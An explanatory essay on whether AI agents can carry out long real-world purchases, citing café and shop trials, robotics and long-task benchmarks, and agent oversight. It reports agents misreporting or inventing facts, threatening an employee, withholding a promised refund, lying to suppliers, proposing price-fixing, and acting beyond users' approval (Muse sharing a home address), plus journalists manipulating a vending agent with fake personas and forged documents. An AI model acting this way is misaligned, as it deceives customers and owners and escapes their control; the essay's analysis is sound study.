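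By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to see how differently it would run the café. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak noticed that Mona now checked the stock much more closely, down to the number of boxes, and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. When Nextgov/FCW visited, the café had no cinnamon buns because Mona hadn't ordered any.

The café's sales started well and then fell. The café took in 10,000 kronor in its first week and 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks, according to Observer and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. By June, a screen on the wall showed that only 18,486 of the original 300,000 kronor remained. That drop overstates the running losses because much of the money went to one-time setup costs.

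In November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. If a typical customer spends 60 kronor, ten purchases bring in 600 kronor, compared with an average of more than 3,000 a day in the first two weeks. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Mona works in cycles of roughly 30 minutes, and each one uses tokens even when the café is empty. A human manager would cost far more than 600 kronor a day, but a café that small would normally have no manager other than its owner.

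### What people still did

Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes the businesses as having no human "decision-makers". Luna's post also says that most of its daily decisions involved no human input. That may be true of orders, prices and shifts, but people at Andon Labs handled many of the steps that required a legal person or physical work.

| Task | What the agents did | What people did |
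|---|---|---|
| Premises | Planned the shop's design and arranged the café's electricity and internet | Signed both leases |
| Official approval | Mona applied for permits for food and outdoor seating | Helped Luna with permits, and handled the café's registration and taxes |
| Staff | Wrote advertisements, interviewed, selected and gave daily instructions | Employed and paid the shop's workers, and carried out the dismissal |
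| Stock | Chose, priced and ordered goods | Unpacked them, filled shelves and reported what was missing |
| Serving customers | Luna took orders by phone and charged the card | Greeted visitors, and made and served the coffee |
| Faults | Reported broken tools | Repaired the software and looked after the café's till |

The founders' descriptions of their role vary. Petersson told *USA Today* that Luna had full autonomy apart from the lease, but he told *Business Insider* that the company had also helped with permits and other legal matters. These tasks were a small part of the work, but neither business could have opened without them.

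Similarly, workers at Andon Market risk little by accepting a job from a program, because their employment contracts guarantee them pay from Andon Labs. An agent with no company behind it would probably find recruiting harder, and its workers would have nobody to sue for unpaid wages. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked who would be to blame if a café customer got food poisoning. For now it would presumably be Andon Labs, and a landlord or an insurer would want to know who is responsible before dealing with an agent.

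The bearing buyer needs much less from people than a shop does. It could hire someone for an hour to receive a delivery, much as Luna hired painters. Evidence from both businesses suggests that current agents can find, instruct and pay such a person, and that the most likely failure is a missing detail, such as the key.

### Persuading people

An agent without money could still try to persuade someone to help. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more relevant here because people had to give money, not just tell a researcher that they agreed.

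Persuasion seems to work much less well when the system hides it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

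Part of this difference may come from the amount of argument rather than the secrecy. A chatbot that waits for a topic to come up may have few chances to discuss it, while an open conversation can cover every objection in one sitting. Either way, a system trying to change many people's minds could go unnoticed only if its effect were small.

Neither experiment tested whether an AI can get a stranger to do a job. Giving to charity is socially approved and takes a minute, whereas signing for 500 bearings for an unknown company might get a warehouse clerk into trouble. The clerk could also agree on the phone and forget by the next day. Paying people makes their help more dependable, and an hour's work costs little, so an agent with a bank account would rarely need to be unusually persuasive.

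### Cars that drive themselves

Driverless cars are the best example of a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in public without a person controlling it. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such taxi service in the United States. Its cars repeat the same cycle many times a second:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, scan the surroundings.
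2. Software works out the car's exact position on a detailed stored map and identifies nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.
3. A model predicts where each of them may move in the next few seconds.
4. The software chooses a path and a speed, and steers, brakes or accelerates.

If the car can't interpret a situation, it can send a question to a person at a remote centre. That person can answer or suggest a route, but the car still does the driving.

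Waymo provided about 15 million rides in 2025. By September of that year, its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reported about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re, co-written with Waymo employees, provides a partly independent check. It counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles and found 9 for property damage and 2 for injuries. Human drivers would have been expected to cause 78 and 26, so the reductions are 88% and 92%. Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate, since a true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 could plausibly produce that count. But even an average of 7 would be 73% below the human figure.

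Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so we would expect only one or two deaths in 127 million miles. Waymo would need to drive several times as far before anyone could say with confidence how its cars compare on fatal crashes.

A fleet can also fail in ways that individual drivers do not. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars had instructions to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But some cars first requested confirmation from the remote centre. It had enough staff for ordinary days, when requests arrive at different times, but not for the many requests that the power cut caused at once. Cars blocked the streets while they waited, and Waymo suspended the service.

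In the same month, Waymo recalled its software because cars in Austin had repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally. One human driver's mistake doesn't change how others drive, but every car with the same software may make the same mistake. The advantage is that a successful correction also reaches every car.

This success took a long time and does not extend to other jobs. Google began the project in 2009, and Waymo opened its fully driverless service to the public in 2020, in one metropolitan area. A Waymo car could carry a box of bearings across San Francisco today, but someone would have to load and unload it.

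### Robots for many tasks

Andon Labs has also tested whether a language model can direct a robot. In its Butter-Bench, from October 2025, the model controls a robot vacuum cleaner in an office, and someone asks it to pass the butter. The model has to find the delivered packages, work out which one contains butter, locate the person who asked, and wait until they have taken it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks on average, compared with 95% for people controlling the same robot.

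The models lost track of direction, or left before the person had taken the butter. Poor grip played no part in these failures, because the vacuum cleaner has no arms. These models are now more than a year old, and the gap may have narrowed considerably since. But Luna's trouble with the electrical cover and Mona's with the locked door are similar failures to understand a physical place, and they came from 2026 models.

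RoboChallenge tests how well models can handle objects with real robot arms. It has 30 tabletop tasks, with ten tries at each. In its first results, from late 2025, the best model succeeded in 43% of tries. A model from the Chinese company Spirit AI reached about 50% in January 2026. Developers could train their models on demonstrations of the same tasks beforehand, so an unfamiliar kitchen would be harder.

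Longer household jobs were harder still. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 of them in a simulated home and provided 10,000 human demonstrations to learn from. The winning team scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished jobs.

Robots do far better when they repeat one task. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported on 11 months of work by its human-shaped robots at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The robots placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. Figure's target was to place over 99% of them correctly. At 99%, a ten-hour shift at that pace would still include about seven misplaced parts, which is acceptable only if a person or machine catches them before the welding starts.

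The company Physical Intelligence reported similar progress that month. After its robots had practised and learned from their mistakes, one made espresso drinks for 13 hours and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These jobs are more varied than BMW's, but the robots still had to practise each one separately.

Some robots on sale also rely on people more than they appear to. When the journalist Joanna Stern tried 1X's $20,000 household robot Neo for *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2025, a remote operator controlled it in every task she saw. Loading three items into a dishwasher took five minutes. An agent could in principle hire such an operator, but it would then still be working through a person.

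### Why robots lag behind

Robots have much less data to learn from than language models. People have been putting text on the internet for decades, but few have recorded the forces in their fingers while they tie a knot. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that it would take a person 100,000 years to read what a large language model is trained on. One of the largest collections of robot data that year, from the company Generalist, held 270,000 hours, or about 31 years of continuous recording.

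Videos of people working can fill part of this gap because they show which movements a task needs, but they don't record how hard a hand is pressing. Robots can practice without limit in simulation, though simulations represent cloth, liquids and soft packaging less accurately than solid objects.

Contact is the second difficulty. A car does its job by not touching anything except the road, while a robot arm has to touch things, and small differences in a surface change what it must do. Suppose two robot fingers lift a bearing of mass m by pressing on opposite sides, each with force N. If μ is the coefficient of friction, the bearing stays in the grip only if

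2 × μ × N ≥ m × g,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a 200-gram bearing with a dry surface and μ = 0.5, each finger must press with about 2 newtons. If the bearing is oily and μ falls to 0.1, each finger needs about 10 newtons. The two bearings may look the same to a camera. A robot could always press with 10 newtons, but the same grip would dent a paper cup. People solve this without thinking, because their fingertips feel an object begin to slip and tighten within a fraction of a second, and most robot hands have a much poorer sense of touch.

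Trial and error also takes more time and money with robots than in software. A program that plays a game can make a million attempts overnight on many computers at once. A single robot that needs a minute for each attempt would take almost two years without a break, and someone would have to put the objects back each time. The robot would also wear out. In the BMW trial, the forearm failed most often. A company can shorten the wait by using a thousand robots, but it then has to buy and repair them all.

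A kitchen robot needs a higher success rate than a system that drafts emails, because a user can delete a bad draft and ask for another. If a robot drops one glass in every hundred, a household that uses ten glasses a day loses about three a month, and someone has to clean up the broken glass.

The bearing buyer can avoid nearly all of this by renting from a storage company that accepts deliveries for its tenants. The carrier brings the boxes, an employee signs for them and puts them in the room, and the program pays a handling fee. The employee would not check that the bearings were the right ones, so the program would have to pay separately for a check, such as a photograph of the part number on each box.

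## Can it stay on course for weeks?

Buying the bearings may take six weeks and a hundred small steps, from the first sign of a shortage to the photograph of the part number. The program has to wait for quotes, chase a late supplier, answer the storage company's questions and pay the rent on time. Nearly all the steps are easy, but a mistake in any one can spoil the purchase.

### How small errors add up

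If each step succeeds independently with probability p and nobody repairs errors, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore completes a 100-step plan only about 37% of the time.

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

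When a plan becomes ten times longer, the error rate per step has to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the same chance of success. An agent can therefore look nearly perfect over ten minutes and still fail at most jobs that last a week.

Real plans can go better or worse than the formula predicts. Many errors, such as a misspelt name in an email, do no harm, but others spread to later steps. If the program records the wrong delivery date, it may do everything afterwards correctly and still send someone to the storage room on the wrong day.

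### Which mistakes an agent can repair

The formula also assumes that the agent never notices a failure. Suppose instead that it checks every step, detects 90% of its failures and tries those steps once more. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.9989,

and the plan of 100 steps succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. Adding this check helps about as much as using a model that makes only a ninth as many errors.

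The benefit depends on how many failures the check detects. If it detects only half of them, the plan succeeds 60% of the time. A model that has misread a part number may well misread it again, so it's better to use a different kind of check, such as comparing the number with the supplier's database.

Some steps also can't be undone and retried. If the agent can check and retry only 95 of the 100 steps, the plan's chance of success drops from 90% to 86%, and the other five steps cause about a third of all failures.

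Payments often can't be reversed. A supplier that has received $2,000 for the wrong bearings may refuse to take them back. An agent also may not know whether a payment went through, for example because the connection dropped before the confirmation arrived. Many payment services let a program attach a unique reference to each payment, so that sending the same request twice doesn't charge the card twice. But this doesn't help an agent that has forgotten the first order, because it will place a second order with a new reference.

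The program can't retry a broken promise either. If it tells the storage company that someone will collect the boxes on Friday and nobody comes, it can apologise and send someone on Monday, but the company may want a deposit next time.

The remedy is to check before an irreversible step. For example, an agent can prepare an order, compare it with the original request and only then pay. This matters less in programming because almost every step is reversible. An agent can run its code, see that it fails and go back to the previous version, losing only time. Most of the evidence on how well agents handle long tasks comes from programming.

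### How METR measures long tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon. METR measures it as follows, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. Researchers collect self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a result that software can score. Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
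2. Skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, try the tasks under much the same conditions as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. Each model attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating.
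4. The researchers fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complex program in which each repair reveals a new fault.

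In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about one hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is roughly three and a half working days, though *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the latest level as about a working week.

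The estimates for the longest tasks are rough. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. People had completed only five of those 31 while being timed, and METR estimated how long the rest would take. Switching to this set of tasks from an older one raised METR's figure for the same model, GPT-5, by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. In April, the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR has since added longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times are still estimates.

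The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon measured at 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

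Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to five hours was therefore a much bigger achievement than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

### What the tasks leave out

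METR's tasks differ from buying bearings in several ways that METR has listed and Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. Software scores every task, so there is little room for value judgements. No other agents take part. Few tasks require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. A buyer has a fixed budget, has to deal with suppliers who want something different, and pays for its mistakes.

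METR's contractors were also new to each task, so a task that METR counts as an hour long may often take much less time for an employee who already knows the company's software. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when software only tested whether it ran.

For its November report, METR added some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of them, models had to design new tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were improving, and at designing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

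Records of ordinary work inside AI companies show lower success rates too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

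In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam compares the length of tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. For real work, he puts the figure at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's to allow for unclear assignments and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because newcomers take longer than experts to do the same task. The rest suggests that agents that succeed on METR's clean tasks do much worse when the assignment is vague.

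### Does a plan have a half-life?

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule for calculating an agent's chance of success on a task of any length from its time horizon. He assumed that the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of a task. If it gets through one hour with probability q, it gets through t hours with probability qᵗ. This is the formula for n steps, with hours in place of steps.

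By definition, the agent succeeds half the time on a task as long as its time horizon, h. So qʰ = ½, and the chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−t/h).

Ord calls h a half-life because radioactive atoms decay by the same rule. With h = 27 hours, an agent has about a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. It completes a 40-hour task 36% of the time, and reaches 99% success only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. To complete 40-hour tasks 99% of the time, it would need a time horizon of about 2,760 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

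The half-life rule fitted METR's early results fairly well, and it explains why high reliability is so much harder than occasional success. However, it overestimates success on short tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. From the 50% figure, the rule predicts 44 minutes for 80%.

The rule can be too pessimistic about long tasks. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of assignments that take about three hours, the rule implies that they should complete 0.46², or 21%, of those that take six. They completed 35% of the assignments in that range. Employees may give agents only the long assignments that suit them, which would raise their success rate on those.

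Both departures make sense if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would have succeeded six times in a row on fewer than 2% of them. Agents fail some short tasks because they lack a necessary skill, and they finish some long ones because every part is familiar.

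METR's own curve allows for a more gradual decline. Its formula is 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where b sets how steeply success falls, and the two figures for GPT-5 imply that b is about 0.81. If a model with a 27-hour horizon had the same slope, the two rules would give these results:

| | Half-life rule | METR's curve with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing a 40-hour task | 36% | 42% |
| Chance of completing a 3-hour task | 93% | 86% |
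| Longest task with 80% success | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Longest task with 99% success | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The last row is the least certain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few faulty tasks could change the result greatly.

A purchasing clerk might spend three hours in total on the bearings, spread over six weeks. A time horizon counts only the hours of work, so by that measure the purchase is well within reach of the best models, at least if buying is as easy for them as programming. But most of the six weeks is waiting, during which the agent's context fills up and the harness shortens it, suppliers change their minds, and strangers send requests. Trials in which an agent runs a business for months are a better test of whether it can cope with these problems.

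### An agent runs the office fridge

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial in spring 2025 in which an agent ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for paying. The agent, which Anthropic named Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had to make a profit without going bankrupt.

Claudius chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It could search the web, and it could keep notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window. It could also email wholesalers and hire people by the hour to fill the shelves, but all these emails went to Andon Labs, which played both parts and later set up Luna's shop and Mona's café.

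Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. But it was a poor trader. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold a diet cola for $3 next to a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free. After one employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, others wanted cubes too. Claudius offered prices without looking up the cost, bought many cubes and sold them at a loss.

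It also invented facts. For a while it told customers to send their payments to an account that did not exist. On 31 March it referred to a conversation with Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another company to fill the shelves. It also said it had gone in person to the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, to sign a contract.

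The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that it had no body, and it sent several alarmed emails to Anthropic's security staff. Eventually it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting that never happened, in which security staff explained that someone had made it believe it was a person as a joke. After that it worked normally. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or why it ended.

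A less spectacular failure matters more for a long plan. Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, even though they made up about 99% of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was handing them out again. It could follow the argument, but it didn't keep to its decision once the conversation had moved on and another customer asked for a discount.

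The shop lost money. Anthropic blamed much of the loss on missing tools and thought Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

### New tools, a checklist and a manager

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the next phase, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the setup and kept the business going. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to set itself reminders. Its stock list now always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect a customer's payment before ordering, but people still had to approve its purchases.

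The business improved a great deal. It expanded to New York and London, and weeks in which it sold goods at a loss became rare. So much changed at once that nobody can say exactly how much the newer models contributed. Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes to be a procedure that required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

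A second agent, Seymour Cash, joined as chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined. After it arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Seymour Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. It refused more than 100 requests to treat a customer generously and approved about eight times as many.

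Anthropic notes that Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor check on Claudius. The two agents sometimes spent the night sending each other increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, which designed and ordered printed clothing, was more useful, probably because it had a separate job and left Claudius free to sell food and drinks.

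Claudius was still easy to lead astray. An employee proposed fixing the price of a large quantity of onions months ahead, and both agents were ready to sign until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When a customer reported thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius tried to hire that customer as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. In a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for this name. Claudius eventually announced that Mihir himself was the new chief executive, and people had to step in.

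### Journalists against the machine

Anthropic's employees gradually lost interest in tricking Claudius, so the company put a machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* and invited the journalists to try. Joanna Stern described the result in the newspaper in December 2025. The agent started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80 by itself. Almost 70 journalists joined the Slack channel where it took requests.

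At first the agent refused inappropriate orders. Then one reporter spent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared everything free for a period. Another told it that charging for goods broke a company rule, so it set its prices to zero again. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. The business ended more than $1,000 in debt.

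The newer version, with Seymour Cash as manager, did better for a time. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet machine produced a forged document saying that the business was a public-benefit company meant to bring joy to the newsroom, along with fake board minutes suspending the manager's powers. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them, and made everything free again.

The longer an agent runs, the more chances people have to trick it. If each message had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of 140 messages would work. An agent that runs a shop for months gives a determined customer as many tries as they like, whereas a human shopkeeper would stop listening long before the hundredth message.

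Dealing with fewer people gives the bearing buyer some protection. It could refuse to discuss anything except bearings, and it has no customers who would benefit from a free PlayStation. But a supplier might claim that an earlier invoice was never paid and send a convincing document as proof. The program should then check its bank records rather than judge whether the document looks genuine.

### A simulated year

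These trials each happened only once, with different customers and changing software, so they can't show how much better one model is than another. Andon Labs built a simulation to make that comparison. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), its founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave each model an imaginary vending machine and $500. The model had to find suppliers, order goods, fill the machine, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2.

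Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most money on average, more than the one person who tried the task, but it lost money in the worst of its five runs. In a typical collapse, a model assumed that an order had arrived on the promised date and tried to stock the machine with goods that weren't there yet. Instead of waiting a day, it decided that the business had failed. One model tried to close the shop and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime.

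In these collapses, the models had treated one false assumption as fact and interpreted everything afterwards on that basis. The collapses didn't generally begin when the context window was full, so forgetting can't fully explain them, and a larger memory would not have prevented all of them.

Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, is harder. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, the model runs the business for a simulated year, over many millions of tokens. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some deliveries come late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

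At its launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of about $5,500, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with about $3,800. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000, which is 13% of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn. By February, staying in business for a year was no longer the main problem, as it had been difficult for the models of early 2025. The models lost money mostly by paying too much and selling too little. Much stronger models have come out since.

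Some of the improvement came from dishonesty. Andon Labs had told the models to do whatever it took to maximise their balance. According to the company's account of the runs, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for a faulty product, then reasoned that every dollar counted and didn't send the money. It also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them and that competitors had offered it lower prices.

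In another version of the test, several agents run competing machines in the same place. Opus 4.6 proposed that they all charge the same prices, and the others agreed. Price-fixing like this would usually be illegal in a real market. Opus 4.6 also sent rivals who asked for advice to expensive suppliers. Andon Labs saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, so it might have been more honest with real people, but the test can't show whether it would have been.

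### From a simulated profit to a real shop

In a simulation, researchers can rerun the same year with a different model, which is impossible in a real shop. A model that goes bankrupt in the simulation, or loses track of its orders by March, would almost certainly do the same in a real shop, but success in the simulation is weaker evidence that a model would succeed in a real one.

The simulated customers buy according to a formula that depends on factors such as price, season and weather. They don't ask for tungsten cubes or claim that the machine is Soviet. The simulation also leaves out goods spoiling in a faulty refrigerator, officials asking for permits, and the trouble with shifts, cameras and missing customers that Luna had in San Francisco.

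The simulation's end date also affects which strategies are profitable. A supplier that discovers a lie in December has no time to retaliate, because the score is final on the last day of the year. A real supplier could stop deliveries, warn others or sue, and a customer who never got a promised refund could complain to the card company. Some of the simulated profit may therefore come from behaviour that would lose money over several years.

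An average also may not show how often a business fails. Five runs that each end with $8,000 have the same average as one run that ends with $30,000 and four that end with $2,500. An investor with a hundred vending machines might be equally happy with either, but someone with a single shop would much prefer the five equal runs. The owner of the bearing buyer is like the person with a single shop, because they have one budget and one storage room.

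### Keeping the plan outside the model

The checklist that helped Claudius is the simplest example of a general approach. Engineers can keep a six-week plan in ordinary software that calls the model for one short step at a time, so the model doesn't have to remember the whole plan.

For the bearings, a database would list every order as requested, paid, shipped, delivered or checked. Each morning, the harness would look for orders that need attention and start a new session for each, with only the relevant facts in the prompt. In one session, the model might ask a supplier why a delivery is late, and in another, it might compare a photograph with a part number. If the model tried to order more bearings while 500 were still on their way, the software would block the order, whatever reasons the model gave.

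With this arrangement, each session only has to do work that would take a person at most a few minutes, and the best models are most reliable on tasks of that length. A false belief in one session can't spread to the next unless the model enters it in the database. The refusal rule would have blocked a repeated order of napkins at Mona's café, and a rule against selling below cost would have prevented most of Claudius's losses on tungsten.

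However, someone has to foresee the steps. A program with five possible states for an order has no state for one where the supplier delivers 300 of the 500 bearings and offers screws instead of the rest. If the software rejects everything unexpected, a person has to deal with it. If it lets the model decide, the model can make the kind of mistake the rules were meant to prevent. An engineer could write most of the rules for such an ordinary purchase in a day, but a machine that chooses its own goals would have to write its own rules and detect when they no longer fit.

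## Could it act without anyone noticing?

Other people are involved in every purchase the program makes. When it orders 500 bearings, the supplier records a sale, the bank moves about $2,000, and an employee of the storage company sees the boxes. But they may not know that a program placed the order, or that its owner never asked for it. So whether the purchase goes unnoticed depends on who is looking and what they would have to notice.

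### Hidden from whom?

The owner is best placed to notice, because only the owner knows what they asked for. An owner who sees an unexpected $2,000 payment to a bearing supplier needs no further evidence that something is wrong, so the purchase stays hidden from them only if they never learn of it.

The seller and the bank take part in the purchase, so they will notice it, but they may not realise that no person decided on it. Many suppliers wouldn't mind as long as the payment clears. The bank's fraud scoring estimates whether a thief is using the card, not whether the cardholder's own software has exceeded its instructions.

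Authorities such as tax offices, customs and the police rarely look at single purchases as they happen. Buying bearings is legal, so they would have no reason to look at this one. If somebody complained, the authorities could demand records from the bank, the supplier and the storage company, and would then know more than any of the three. Sellers of explosives and some medicines, however, must check who is buying them.

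### The traces of one purchase

Even a small order leaves records in several places.

| Trace | What it shows | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Account with the supplier | A name, an email address and past orders | The supplier, and the owner if the account is theirs |
| Payment record | The amount, the date and who received the money | The bank, the supplier, and the owner on a statement |
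| Delivery address | Where the boxes went and who signed for them | The supplier, the carrier and the storage company |
| Messages | Quotes, questions and the order confirmation | The supplier, and anyone who reads the program's mailbox |
| System logs | Each tool call and its result | The owner, or the company that runs the agent |
| Running costs | Payments for tokens or a subscription | The owner and the AI company |

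Consumer products also create records. Meta's agent Muse pays with a card number generated for each transaction and asks before it spends money, according to PPC Land. Techlicious reports that Meta also promises a notification before any sensitive action and a full audit trail of what the agent did. If all this works as described, Muse should ask its owner before each purchase and leave two records of it, one in the card transactions and one in the audit trail.

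Running costs are a much weaker trace. Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) reports that the basic version of Muse is free and heavier use costs $20 or $100 a month. A flat fee is the same whether the agent buys bearings or answers questions about the weather. Paying by the token would reveal little more, since a trade task in Alibaba.com's test cost less than nine cents.

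The rent on the storage room is easier to spot because it recurs. Suppose the owner has a 20% chance of noticing any one unfamiliar line on a bank statement. The order and twelve monthly rents make 13 lines, so the chance of noticing at least one of them within a year is

1 − 0.8¹³ = 0.95, or 95%.

This assumes the owner's chances are independent from month to month. An owner who never opens the statements will miss all 13 lines, and one who sets up an alert for every payment will probably see the first within minutes. Kiplinger recommends such alerts and a separate account holding only a limited amount for people who let an agent shop for them.

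### Unauthorised or covert?

An action can be unauthorised without being covert, and an owner can also authorise a covert action. For example, a man who tells his agent to buy his wife a birthday present without her finding out has authorised both the purchase and the secrecy.

To show that a system acted covertly, an investigator needs evidence that it did something to hide the action, such as making a false statement or deleting a record. It is not enough that nobody noticed, because the owner may not have looked. If the system recorded a purchase openly, the owner can find it by reading the records more often, but this helps less if the system has falsified them.

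### Agents that went further than their users asked

In late September 2026, Matt Robb of Toronto let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. One of them was a keyboard priced at 15 Canadian dollars. Muse agreed to sell it for $10, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup time, according to Daily Pakistan (2026). Robb says he did not approve any of this.

NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

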